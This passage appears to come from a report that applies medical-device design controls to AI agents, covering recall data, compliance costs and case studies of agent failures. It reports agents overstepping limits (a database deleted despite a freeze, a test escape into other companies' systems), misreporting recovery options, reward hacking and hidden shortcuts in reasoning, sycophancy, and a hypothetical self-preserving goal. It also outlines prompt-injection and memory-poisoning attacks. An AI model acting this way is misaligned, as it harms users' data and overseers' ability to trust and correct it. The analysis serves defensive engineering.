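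Ren and colleagues found weaker support for the link with clinical evidence. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjusting for other features, the clearest association was for devices whose records didn't make clear whether there had been a study. Their risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times as high, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which is consistent with no effect. Products that combined software with hardware had more than four times the risk, a much stronger association.

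Every company in both studies had to validate its design, so neither study compares devices with and without design controls. A public summary that mentions no clinical test doesn't mean there was no validation. At most, the results suggest that more demanding validation is associated with fewer recalls.

### Why the recall data can't settle the effect

Nobody knows how many recalls there would have been without design controls. The rule applied to every maker of a class II or III device from the same date, so there is no similar group of exempt companies to compare with. Devices also became more complex. A pump that once had a dial now has a screen, a drug library and a network connection, so it can fail in many more ways. Recalls could therefore have risen even if the controls prevented a large share of design faults.

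Changes in reporting make the trend even harder to interpret. The FDA attributes most of the rise between 2003 and 2012 to makers of radiology devices, which came under public scrutiny in 2010, and to companies that its inspectors had cited for failing to report recalls properly. Without those two groups, recalls rose by 27% instead of 97%. The lower figure is also imperfect, because it excludes recalls for real faults in those companies' products.

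Fierce Healthcare's *Med device recalls double* reports that US spending on medical devices also rose, by 112% between 2001 and 2010, slightly more than recalls rose over a similar period. It quotes an FDA official who said that "the rate of recall lags industry growth". Spending is a poor measure of the number of devices in use, but its growth shows that recalls could double without each device becoming more dangerous. More inspections may also have uncovered more faults. MedTech Intelligence's *Trends in Medical Device Recalls* cites a 2018 FDA report of a 46% increase in device inspections since 2007.

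Good design records can increase the number of recalls. They help a company trace a fault to one component and recall the products that contain it. Without them, the company may treat each complaint as an isolated failure. Better records also make it easier to identify design as the cause.

A stronger study would compare injuries per device in use for class I products, most of which the rule exempted, and class II products, before and after June 1998. This would be difficult because class I devices seldom injure anyone and the number in use is often unknown. Researchers could also compare makers of similar products to see whether those with better design files had fewer injuries later. The FDA is well placed to do this because it receives both inspection findings and injury reports. When it replaced the old regulation in 2024, it described the 1996 requirements as "effective" but gave no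 injury or recall figures in support.

The best evidence for the controls is therefore indirect. Design faults cause many recalls, experienced engineers judge that most of those faults were preventable, and experiments support some individual practices, such as traceability. The controls have probably prevented some deaths, but given the infusion pumps, it is hard to believe that they prevented 73% of the deaths due to design.

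### How an unsafe device can comply

A company can have every required record and still sell a dangerous product if its requirements leave out a hazard. Of the 342 software faults that Wallace and Kuhn had enough information to classify, they attributed 43% to faulty logic, 24% to faulty calculations, and only 7% to requirements errors and omissions. The 7% figure is probably too low. They usually recorded a logic fault when two simultaneous events made a device misbehave, although the developers may never have specified what the device should do in that case.

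The infusion pump's weight screen shows how this can happen. Suppose the requirement is that the pump accept any weight from 1 to 300 and calculate the dose from it. A nurse enters 150, meaning pounds, and the pump treats it as kilograms and gives 2.2 times the right dose. The pump meets its requirement and passes its test, and the traceability matrix has no gaps. The error would be found only if someone had listed confusion over units as a hazard or watched nurses use the pump during validation.

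Outside checks are poorly suited to finding such omissions. An inspector can easily see that a hazard analysis is missing, but needs to know the product well to recognize a bad one. The maker of the Therac-25, for example, did a safety analysis, but it was poor. Design reviews are meant to supply that expertise, but the reviewers usually work for the company that wants to launch the product.

Companies can also write the documents after the design is finished, as they often do with traceability links. The FDA estimates that a small company spends 249 hours a year verifying its designs and 3 hours compiling the design history file, which suggests why this is tempting. A team that writes its requirements to match the finished product gets most of the visible evidence with a fraction of the effort. The file may be accurate, but the analysis came too late to change the design. Dates give some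 protection against this, because a hazard analysis first saved a week before release can't have influenced decisions made a year earlier.

These weaknesses matter more when inspections are rare, because a company could design, sell and withdraw a product between visits. In 2008 GAO told Congress that the FDA was not meeting a legal requirement to inspect domestic makers of class II and III devices every two years. FDA officials estimated that they inspected domestic makers of class II devices about every five years and foreign makers about every 27 years.

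Finding a problem doesn't guarantee a quick correction, either. In 2010 the FDA ordered Baxter to recall and destroy as many as 200,000 Colleague infusion pumps, after working with the company since 1999 to correct their faults. Recalls also take time to reach the public record. In fiscal year 2012, the FDA posted a recall's classification an average of 257 days after the company learned of the problem. The FDA's local office didn't know about the problem for the first 99 of those days, on average.

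Poor reporting and poor quality procedures also tend to occur together. Of the companies that inspectors cited for failing to report recalls properly between 2003 and 2012, 97% also received citations under the quality system regulation, which includes design controls. This may be partly because inspectors who find one violation look harder for others.

### What the controls cost makers now

The most detailed recent cost figures come from the FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*, its economic analysis of the rule that took effect in February 2026. The FDA took the hours for each design control task from its 1996 analysis and applied 2022 wages, doubled to cover overheads. It assumed that companies would save 10% of this effort, so the implied full cost is ten times the savings.

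| Employees | Hours a year on design controls | Hours on verification and validation | Implied cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 431 | 249 | $49,000 |
| 20–99 | 1,460 | 809 | $166,000 |
| 100–249 | 3,049 | 1,619 | $348,000 |
| 250 or more | 8,263 | 4,047 | $950,000 |

The work takes about a fifth of one employee's year for the smallest group in the table and about four full-time employees for the largest. These are averages across very different products, and the hours date from a time when few devices had much software. Automated testing may have reduced the work since then, while larger programs and cybersecurity have added to it.

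Small companies faced the highest costs relative to their sales when the rule was new. ERG estimated that the whole rule would cost companies with fewer than 20 employees 1.36% of the value of their shipments, compared with 0.01% for those with 250 or more. Large companies could spread the cost over more sales and already followed many of the procedures. The FDA expected small companies to need simpler documents and offered them manuals and workshops.

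Neither analysis estimates the cost of delay. By the FDA's estimate of hours, verification and validation at a company with 20 to 99 employees would take one engineer about five months, or five engineers one month if they could divide the work. In the 1990s, companies told the FDA that the rule would slow innovation. ERG accepted that the rule might discourage products with small or uncertain profits, but judged that it wouldn't substantially reduce innovation, especially in devices with large medical benefits.

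Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial costs. If a new device would prevent 40 deaths a year and design controls delay it by three months, 10 people die who might have lived. Those deaths should be weighed against the 36 to 44 deaths a year that the FDA expected design controls to prevent. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a company that finds a fault early avoids a redesign later. ERG reported that most industry experts expected design controls to shorten development for this reason, but it could not quantify the saving.

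### The savings from ending duplicate quality systems

Before 2026, a company that sold devices both in the United States and abroad often had to satisfy the FDA's regulation and ISO 13485 separately. The FDA estimates that ending this duplication will save $540 million a year and cost $8.2 million, a net saving of about $532 million. FDA experts expected companies' effort to fall by 5% to 25%. The agency used 10% for its main estimate, and the full range gives savings of $270 million to $1.35 billion a year.

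Design controls account for $539 million of the estimated $577 million in yearly savings before discounting. That share is hard to reconcile with the sources of savings the FDA describes, such as joint audits, shared training and fewer separate files. Verification alone accounts for $268 million, yet a company that has tested a pump once can normally use the result under both sets of rules. If the 10% reduction applied only to work outside design controls, the saving would be about $39 million a year.

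The FDA also attributes design control savings to every type of establishment it counts. About a fifth of these establishments are businesses such as contract manufacturers, sterilisers and repackagers, many of which design nothing. In 1996 the agency had counted design control costs only for companies that design devices. About three quarters of the savings go to establishments outside the United States. One commenter said the savings would be negligible at first and minor later. The FDA replied that this might be true of some companies, and kept its estimate.

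The smallest companies gain nothing from the change. The FDA assumes that the 5,352 domestic manufacturing establishments with fewer than ten employees sell only in the United States and have never followed ISO 13485. They therefore have no duplicate system to give up, but must still learn the new rule and update their documents. The cost is modest. Even if they bore the entire $8.2 million a year, each would pay about $1,500.

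## Documented agent failures checked against each control

Medical device recalls give only indirect evidence that design controls prevent harm, and most devices are very different from agents. Another way to judge the controls is to ask whether they would have stopped AI failures that have already happened. A control counts as stopping a failure if a team applying it competently, with what people knew at the time, would have identified the hazard and had to run a check that the product would have failed.

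### Verdicts and the problem of hindsight

Each control gets one of three verdicts:

- Caught: competent use of the control would have exposed the problem in time.
- Conditional: the control would have exposed the problem only if somebody had written the right requirement.
- Missed: the developer could have completed the control properly and still gone ahead.

A check fails in hazard analysis when the design doesn't adequately control a hazard, in a traceability matrix when a cell is blank, in verification when a result misses its pass mark, and in change control when a review or a repeated test stops the change. The verdicts cover each control separately and assume only the requirements that the public record shows the company had.

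Hindsight makes almost any failure look foreseeable, as it may have done for the panel behind the FDA's 1996 forecast. One precaution is to treat a hazard as foreseeable only if the company or other engineers had recognised it before the failure. Some bias remains, because a thorough analysis may list a hundred hazards, and the one that later causes harm will seem more obvious than the rest.

The cases are also a biased sample, so they can't show what share of all agent failures the controls would catch. Each became public because a user complained, a researcher found a flaw or a company chose to explain itself, and each has a cause clear enough to discuss.

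### Agents with access to live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing an AI agent from Replit that builds and runs apps. He had put the project under a freeze, which meant nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

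When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked and ignored an instruction to wait for approval. Its explanation is weak evidence about the cause because it is only more text from the same model. The database setup is a better explanation. According to SaaStr, Replit's apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, so an agent that could change test data could also delete real data. The freeze evidently didn't remove that access.

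Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the company began separating the two kinds of database that weekend. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent can read a copy of the live database but can't change it.

Hazard analysis would have caught this failure, because an analyst using STPA would have seen that deleting a table is unsafe when it holds live data. The remedy was familiar, since software teams had kept development and live databases apart for decades. Some of Replit's customers had no training in programming, so it was more important for Replit to provide the separation itself.

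Traceability and verification are rated "conditional" because there is no public sign that Replit had a written requirement to protect live data from the agent. If it had, a tester could easily have checked compliance by sending a delete command to a live database through the agent's tools, without involving the model. Under the old arrangement, the command would presumably have succeeded the first time. Change control is rated "missed" because no known change to Replit's product led to the deletion. The hazard arose when a customer put real data into an app that had begun as an experiment.

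The agent's false statement about recovery is a separate failure. Replit had backups and a way to restore them, but Lemkin at first relied on the agent to tell him whether they would work. He told Fortune he should have challenged the agent's answer. A better design would show the available backups on a screen whose contents the agent doesn't write.

Similar accidents followed. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). That is too fast for an employee watching the screen to be a useful safeguard. In October an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Too little is known about the design of either system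 to score it against the four controls. But judging these cases relies much less on hindsight, because the Replit case had been in the news for months and anyone giving an agent this kind of access could have known the danger.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security software, so it has an interest in a high count, but even a much smaller number would justify checking what an agent can delete.

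### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The case is useful here even though ChatGPT is a chatbot and not an agent, because agents also depend on models that suppliers update, and because OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the failure.

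OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

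The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's behaviour tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Hazard analysis would have caught the problem, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Traceability would have caught it too. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune in another article (2025). But none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for it. A traceability matrix would have shown this as a requirement with an empty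 test cell, like the unreadable photo in the refund agent example.

Verification is conditional because a rule against sycophancy can't be tested until someone defines a measure and a pass mark. A tester could ask the same question on behalf of two users with opposite opinions, count how often the model agrees with both, and compare the result with the older version's. Such a test would probably have detected the difference, since users noticed it within two days.

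Change control is also conditional, even though a change caused this failure. OpenAI already had a procedure for reviewing updates, with automated tests, hands-on testing, safety checks and a trial, but none of them measured sycophancy. The trial was misleading, because people often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could score better. The experts' doubts were the best warning OpenAI had, but the procedure gave the experts no formal power to stop a release.

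OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also admitted it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A developer whose agent ran on a model updated without notice would have had no reason to repeat any tests.

### Commands in an outsider's email

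In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the message, follow the instructions and leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it hadn't affected any customers.

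Prompt injection was already a known hazard, and Microsoft had a filter meant to recognise it, but the researchers worded their email to get past it. Identifying the hazard was therefore not enough to produce a test that exposed the weakness, so the verdict on hazard analysis is conditional.

The right requirement would have covered how the data got out. For example, it could have prohibited any answer based on an outsider's text from making the employee's browser contact any address automatically. Ordinary code can enforce this whether or not the model follows the instructions in the email. Microsoft had some restrictions on links and addresses, but the researchers also got around those, so the requirement would have had to be stricter.

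Verification is conditional for the same reason. Testing with a fixed set of hostile emails could have missed the flaw, because the researchers designed theirs to differ from the ones the filter recognised. A tester would have had a better chance of finding it by assuming that the model had already obeyed the email, then looking for any route by which data could leave.

Traceability would have missed the flaw, because Microsoft could have filled in every cell of the matrix row, listing prompt injection as the hazard, a filter as the design element and a successful test of that filter. Change control would also have missed it, since there was no known change to review.

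### Shortcuts that models learned

A model trained to earn a high score may learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an attempt to discourage this that went wrong. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly also covered the reasoning the model wrote before it answered.

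The model learned to mention shortcuts less often but kept taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same.

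Hazard analysis would probably have caught this. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which a model penalised for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning learned to hide them. Unless Google's run came before that, the hazard had already been described in published research.

The other three controls depend on a requirement such as "changing the reasoning but not the answer must not change the reward". A tester could check this before training began, using a few pairs of responses that differ only in their reasoning. Traceability would then link the requirement to the code that passes text to the penalty, and anyone reviewing a change to the penalty would know to check which text it covered. Without such a requirement, an engineer might have measured success by how often the model mentioned shortcuts, and the 61% fall would have looked like a clear pass.

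Only Google could have applied these controls. A company that rents a finished model can't inspect the penalties used in its training, and testing its own agent might not reveal that the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

In a second case, Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded the answers, and the trick spread to other agents in 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

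Someone had evidently foreseen the hazard, because the instructions forbade it. But an instruction is the weakest kind of risk control, and hazard analysis depends on a requirement for the grading program itself. For example, the requirement could be that the program must never accept a proof that a separate proof checker rejects.

Verification also needed a requirement that applied to the agents as a group. If only one agent in 100 would have found the exploit by itself, a tester who ran each agent separately would have measured a cheating rate of about 1%, far below the 14% that occurred once the exploit had spread.

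Traceability would probably have missed the problem. A reviewer might have distrusted a rule enforced only by an instruction, but the matrix could still have had an entry in every cell. Change control would have missed it because neither the agents' design nor the grading program changed during the run. The information available to the agents did change, but a developer would normally treat that as input. The agents that reported the cheating were useful, but a developer couldn't count on them as a safeguard without specifying that behaviour and testing how reliably it occurs.

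### The verdicts compared

| Case | Main cause | Hazard analysis | Traceability | Verification | Change control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Agent could change live data | Caught | Conditional | Conditional | Missed |
| GPT-4o update | Training changes with an untested joint effect | Caught | Caught | Conditional | Conditional |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Assistant obeyed outside text and could leak data | Conditional | Missed | Conditional | Missed |
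| Google's training penalty | Penalty covered the model's reasoning | Caught | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| DeepMind's mathematics agents | Agents exploited the grading program | Conditional | Missed | Conditional | Missed |

Hazard analysis catches three of the five cases, more than any other control. More than half of the verdicts are conditional. These include every verdict on verification, because verification only tests requirements that someone thought to specify.

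The controls could do more together than the separate verdicts suggest, since a hazard found at the first stage should lead to a requirement and a test. Applied in order, they would probably have stopped the Replit deletion, the GPT-4o update and the training penalty. Preventing the Copilot and DeepMind failures would still have depended on someone writing a demanding requirement about the right part of the system.

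Change control performs worst of the controls, which is surprising because changes made after release caused most software recalls of medical devices from 1992 to 1998. The choice of cases may explain the difference. Only the GPT-4o failure began with an update to a released product, and five cases are too few to show how often updates cause harm.

Some verdicts are debatable. A stricter reviewer could mark hazard analysis as missed for Copilot, because Microsoft had already considered ways for data to leave and its restrictions still failed. A more lenient one could mark traceability as caught for Replit, arguing that any competent matrix for a database tool would include live data. The verdicts also depend heavily on the controls being applied competently. Infusion pump makers were legally required to follow design controls and still sold pumps with confusing screens.

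### Failures in larger samples

Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced the best-known classification of agent failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). MAST covers systems in which several agents divide a task, for example one writing code and another reviewing it. It sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven such systems into 14 types, grouped in three classes.

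| Class | Share of failures | Examples | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44% | Agents repeat steps, don't know when to stop or break the task's rules | Cap the number of steps; check the log against the rules |
| Coordination | 32% | An agent acts against its own reasoning or doesn't ask for missing information | Test whole runs; define what each agent must pass on |
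| Checking | 24% | Agents stop early, skip a check or approve a bad result | Make the check compulsory; use ordinary code where possible |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, connects the three classes to three places where people can intervene: the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents and the criteria for a finished job. Developers decide all three during design, so the controls apply to each class in some way.

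Better requirements would not necessarily have prevented the 44% of failures, because when an agent breaks the rules of its task, the rules already exist. Ordinary code can detect or prevent some types of failure without relying on a model's judgement, including repeated steps, missed stopping points, skipped checks, early stops and lost conversation history. These make up about 45% of the total, and none of them is a coordination failure. The rest depend much more on what the model decides, and a requirement such as "ask for clarification when necessary" is as hard to turn into a test as "escalate when appropriate".

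Before writing a requirement against a pattern of behavior, a developer should check that it is more common in failures than in successes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Repetition was therefore a normal part of the work, and a strict ban on it might have made the agent worse.

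The shares are also approximate because a language model labelled the full set of runs. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating multi-agent systems, found that language-model judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions. Failed runs often finish without an error message, which makes the cause harder to locate.

The labels also don't separate accidents from attacks. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, matches prompt injection to several MAST types, including breaking the task's rules and drifting away from the goal. If a hidden command diverts the refund agent, the log may look much like the log of an ordinary mistake. The developer needs to know whether it was an attack, because a clearer prompt may reduce mistakes but won't stop a determined fraudster.

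Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't prevent all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this finding to justify having several agents do the same step and comparing their answers. The argument is convincing for faults in how a developer connects the agents, but the exact shares of failures are less convincing because they come from older models and will have changed as models improved. Most of the tasks were also programming and mathematics problems, where a failure means a wrong answer, and few could have hurt anyone.

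Less evidence exists about agents that work alone, like the refund agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a study of 120 trajectories as the most systematic effort so far.

### How many failures a developer needs to see

A developer can add to a hazard list by studying failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how quickly this reveals types of failure, using 3,211 failed runs classified into 26 specific types. The study counted how many types appeared in random samples of different sizes.

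| Failed runs in the sample | Average share of the 26 types found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty failures were enough to reveal every broad category and about 21 of the 26 specific types. The remaining types, which included sycophancy, misreading a tool's output and refusing to revise an answer, took far longer to appear. Any of these three could be serious in some settings.

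If an agent fails in 5% of runs, its developer needs about 1,000 runs to collect 50 failures and 40,000 to collect 2,000. The percentages cover only failure types that appeared in the 3,211 runs, so they leave out any that had yet to occur. The practical approach for a small company is to study the first 50 or so failures and use published lists to look for the rare ones.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a list of agent failures in April 2025 as *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. The team drew on its own tests of agents and on interviews with people outside the company. The taxonomy separates failures that are new with agents from older AI failures that agents make more serious. It also separates security problems from safety problems. Unlike MAST, it doesn't report how often each failure occurs.

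Design controls cover many of the failures on Microsoft's list. Wrong permissions, poor isolation between systems, too much independence and ways round human approval concern what the agent can do, so an analyst can find them in the control structure and a developer can test the limits in code. An organisation's loss of knowledge as agents take over its work is harder to address, because it develops over months of use and no test before release would reveal it.

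The taxonomy includes an experiment on an email assistant with a memory. The red team sent it an email that planted a false instruction in the memory, and the assistant later forwarded internal messages to the attacker. The attack worked in about 40% of attempts. After the team changed the assistant's prompt to encourage it to check its memory before replying, the attack's success rate rose above 80%.

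A developer might have made the same change to improve the assistant's answers. Change control would catch the effect if the developer reran the security tests after editing the prompt, but a test of answer quality alone might show only an improvement. The same could happen with the refund agent if its developer adds notes on past customers and reruns only the test that compares its decisions with those of staff.

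### Learned goals and attackers who adapt

The controls can partly address shortcuts because developers know about them and can measure them. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models took shortcuts on everyday tasks. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who switched an agent from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash could see a similar increase if the agent's work resembled the test. Repeating a test for shortcuts after every change of model would catch this.

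Design controls may miss a learned goal that nobody has thought of. For example, a model might learn in training to prefer outcomes that keep its own work from being replaced. The refund agent's developer would have no reason to write a requirement against this, and tests of refunds might never show it. If the model could recognise a test, even a well-chosen scenario might give a false result. Reading the model's reasoning might not help either, since in Google's training run the reasoning became less informative just as the model's behaviour got worse.

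The limits in the payment system would still leave the refund agent few ways to pursue a hidden aim. This protection weakens as an agent gains access and skill. Agents have also escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google confirmed such a case in September 2026. Developers of highly capable agents therefore have to test whether the model can defeat the limits, which takes much more skill than checking that a payment system refuses $201.

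Attackers pose a similar difficulty because, unlike a faulty pump battery, they adapt to safeguards. Someone whose email is blocked by a filter will reword it and try again. After release, the developer has to analyse each new attack and test the fix, and attackers won't wait the weeks that a careful review might take.

Design controls are most useful against attackers when the developer assumes that some attacks will succeed. If Copilot had had no way to send data out, EchoLeak's email could still have manipulated it, but the attacker would have received no data. An assistant that has to write to outsiders can't be fully protected this way, so its developer would have to restrict which data it can read while it handles an outsider's message. If an agent needs both private data and free communication with strangers, no requirement yet removes the risk without preventing the agent from doing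 part of its job.

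## What adopting the controls would ask of AI developers

AI developers already test and document their agents to very different degrees, so adopting design controls would be much more work for some than for others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched public sources for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 widely used agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. It found all eight kinds for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one kind each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

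### What developers publish before release

The largest AI companies publish a system card with each important model, describing its tests and safeguards. Most also have a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Some add a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an unusually detailed appendix on Dots, always-on agents that read email, use connected apps and follow up on tasks unprompted. Before launch, OpenAI ran 100 simulations in which an agent received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and no attack succeeded. In another test, an attacking program rewrote its email after each failure, but all 2,638 attempts failed. Human testers, however, found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, so OpenAI changed the confirmation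 policy and retested selected scenarios.

These figures let an outsider check the strength of the evidence. The 2,638 attempts came from 100 chains in which each email built on the last. Counting chains, the 3/*n* rule puts the true success rate below 3%. Counting attempts as if they were independent would put it below about 0.11%.

The appendix doesn't state what result would have stopped the launch. In one test, Dots worked through a series of tasks in which the limits of their authority kept changing. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for moderate overreach, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. It found no severe breaches but gives no acceptable rate for moderate ones, which clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 would have required it to set before the test. OpenAI does set numerical thresholds for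 dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, but they determine which safeguards a model needs, not whether a product works properly.

Most agents have much less documentation. At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 agents in the index had a system card for the agent itself rather than for the model inside it, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25. Agents for businesses, the kind a shop would probably buy, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty.

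Disclosure may also be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 index changed many of the questions and added new companies. But some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish.

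### The design file, item by item

The table compares what the leading companies publish with the contents of a device maker's design file.

| Item | What leading companies publish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Usage policies and product descriptions, usually very broad | Partial |
| Hazard analysis | Analysis of a few extreme hazards, such as help with biological weapons; some lists of everyday ones | Partial |
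| Requirements | Behaviour specifications, mostly without pass marks | Partial |
| Traceability matrix | Nothing found | Undisclosed or absent |
| Verification plan | Test descriptions; thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Partial |
| Verification results | Many results for models, fewer for agents | Present at the largest companies |
| Validation | Some trials on real tasks and by employees | Partial |
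| Review and approval | Names of committees; sometimes who decides | Partial |
| Change records | Dated corrections to system cards; some descriptions of product changes | Partial |
| Control of bought models | Little from companies that build on another company's model | Mostly undisclosed |

The first item may be the hardest for a general-purpose agent. OpenAI describes Dots as "built to handle everything", which sets no limit on the uses a hazard analyst would have to consider. OpenAI could instead write a separate statement for each kind of action, such as spending money or sending messages to strangers, and analyse the hazards of each.

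Verification results are the strongest item, but outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model has already seen the questions, its score may overstate how well it handles new ones, as would the score of a refund agent whose developer tuned the prompt on the test emails.

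Approval is a weak point even at companies with detailed documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, gave none more than a C+ overall. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and its criteria reflect that. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also reports that four companies, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. A design file would record who made such a change and why, but it wouldn't prevent it.

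An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no work. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They invited every developer to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Some records exist but remain private. For example, OpenAI published only a summary of its Safeguards Report on Dots because the full version could help attackers. OpenAI's advisory group used the report to recommend whether to launch.

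Cases where a test is known not to have been done are much rarer. OpenAI states that it didn't require separate tests of GPT-6 Luna, one of its other models, for the most dangerous level of biological capability, because Luna had scored below an earlier model on every test for the level beneath. Readers can at least judge that reason. The missing sycophancy test for GPT-4o is another such case. For most agents and hazards, nobody outside the company can tell whether a test was kept secret or never done.

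A company that builds an agent on another company's model needs to know which protections come with the model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had largely dealt with some child safety problems in its new models by changing the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai. A developer who builds on the same models writes a different system prompt, so their agent wouldn't automatically have that protection. In a design file, the developer would have to list the protection as a risk control and show that the agent has it.

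### The cost of enough test runs

By the 3/*n* rule, the number of test runs depends on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, gives the launch price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If the refund agent reads 20,000 tokens per run, including the returns policy and its tool results, and writes 2,000, each run would cost $0.30. A coding agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $25 per run. These token counts are assumptions, and discounts for repeated input could lower the cost considerably.

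| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Refund agent | Coding agent | Time for a person to judge every run, at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $90 | $7,500 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $900 | $75,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $9,000 | $750,000 | 2,500 hours |

If each run of the refund agent takes two minutes and the developer does 50 at a time, 30,000 runs take 20 hours, but a person would need more than a year to judge them. The developer therefore saves the most time by writing requirements that a program can check, such as whether the agent requested a payment.

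Changing an agent's model shows what the controls cost in practice. Testing R2 on 1,000 pairs of emails, with each unaltered email run twice, takes 3,000 runs. R5 takes another 400 and R7 another 600, and the 4,000 runs cost $1,200 in total. The work might also include a week of searching for new hostile wordings, 17 hours of reading 200 trajectories, and 12 hours of comparing the two models on live emails and reviewing the results. Those roughly 70 hours would cost about $8,000 at the rate of roughly $114 an hour implied by the FDA's figures for small device makers.

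These numbers are for an agent that passes the first time. After each failed test, the developer has to change the design and test again on fresh cases. The first design file would also take more work than an update, because the developer has to write the hazard analysis and requirements from scratch.

### Release cycles of weeks

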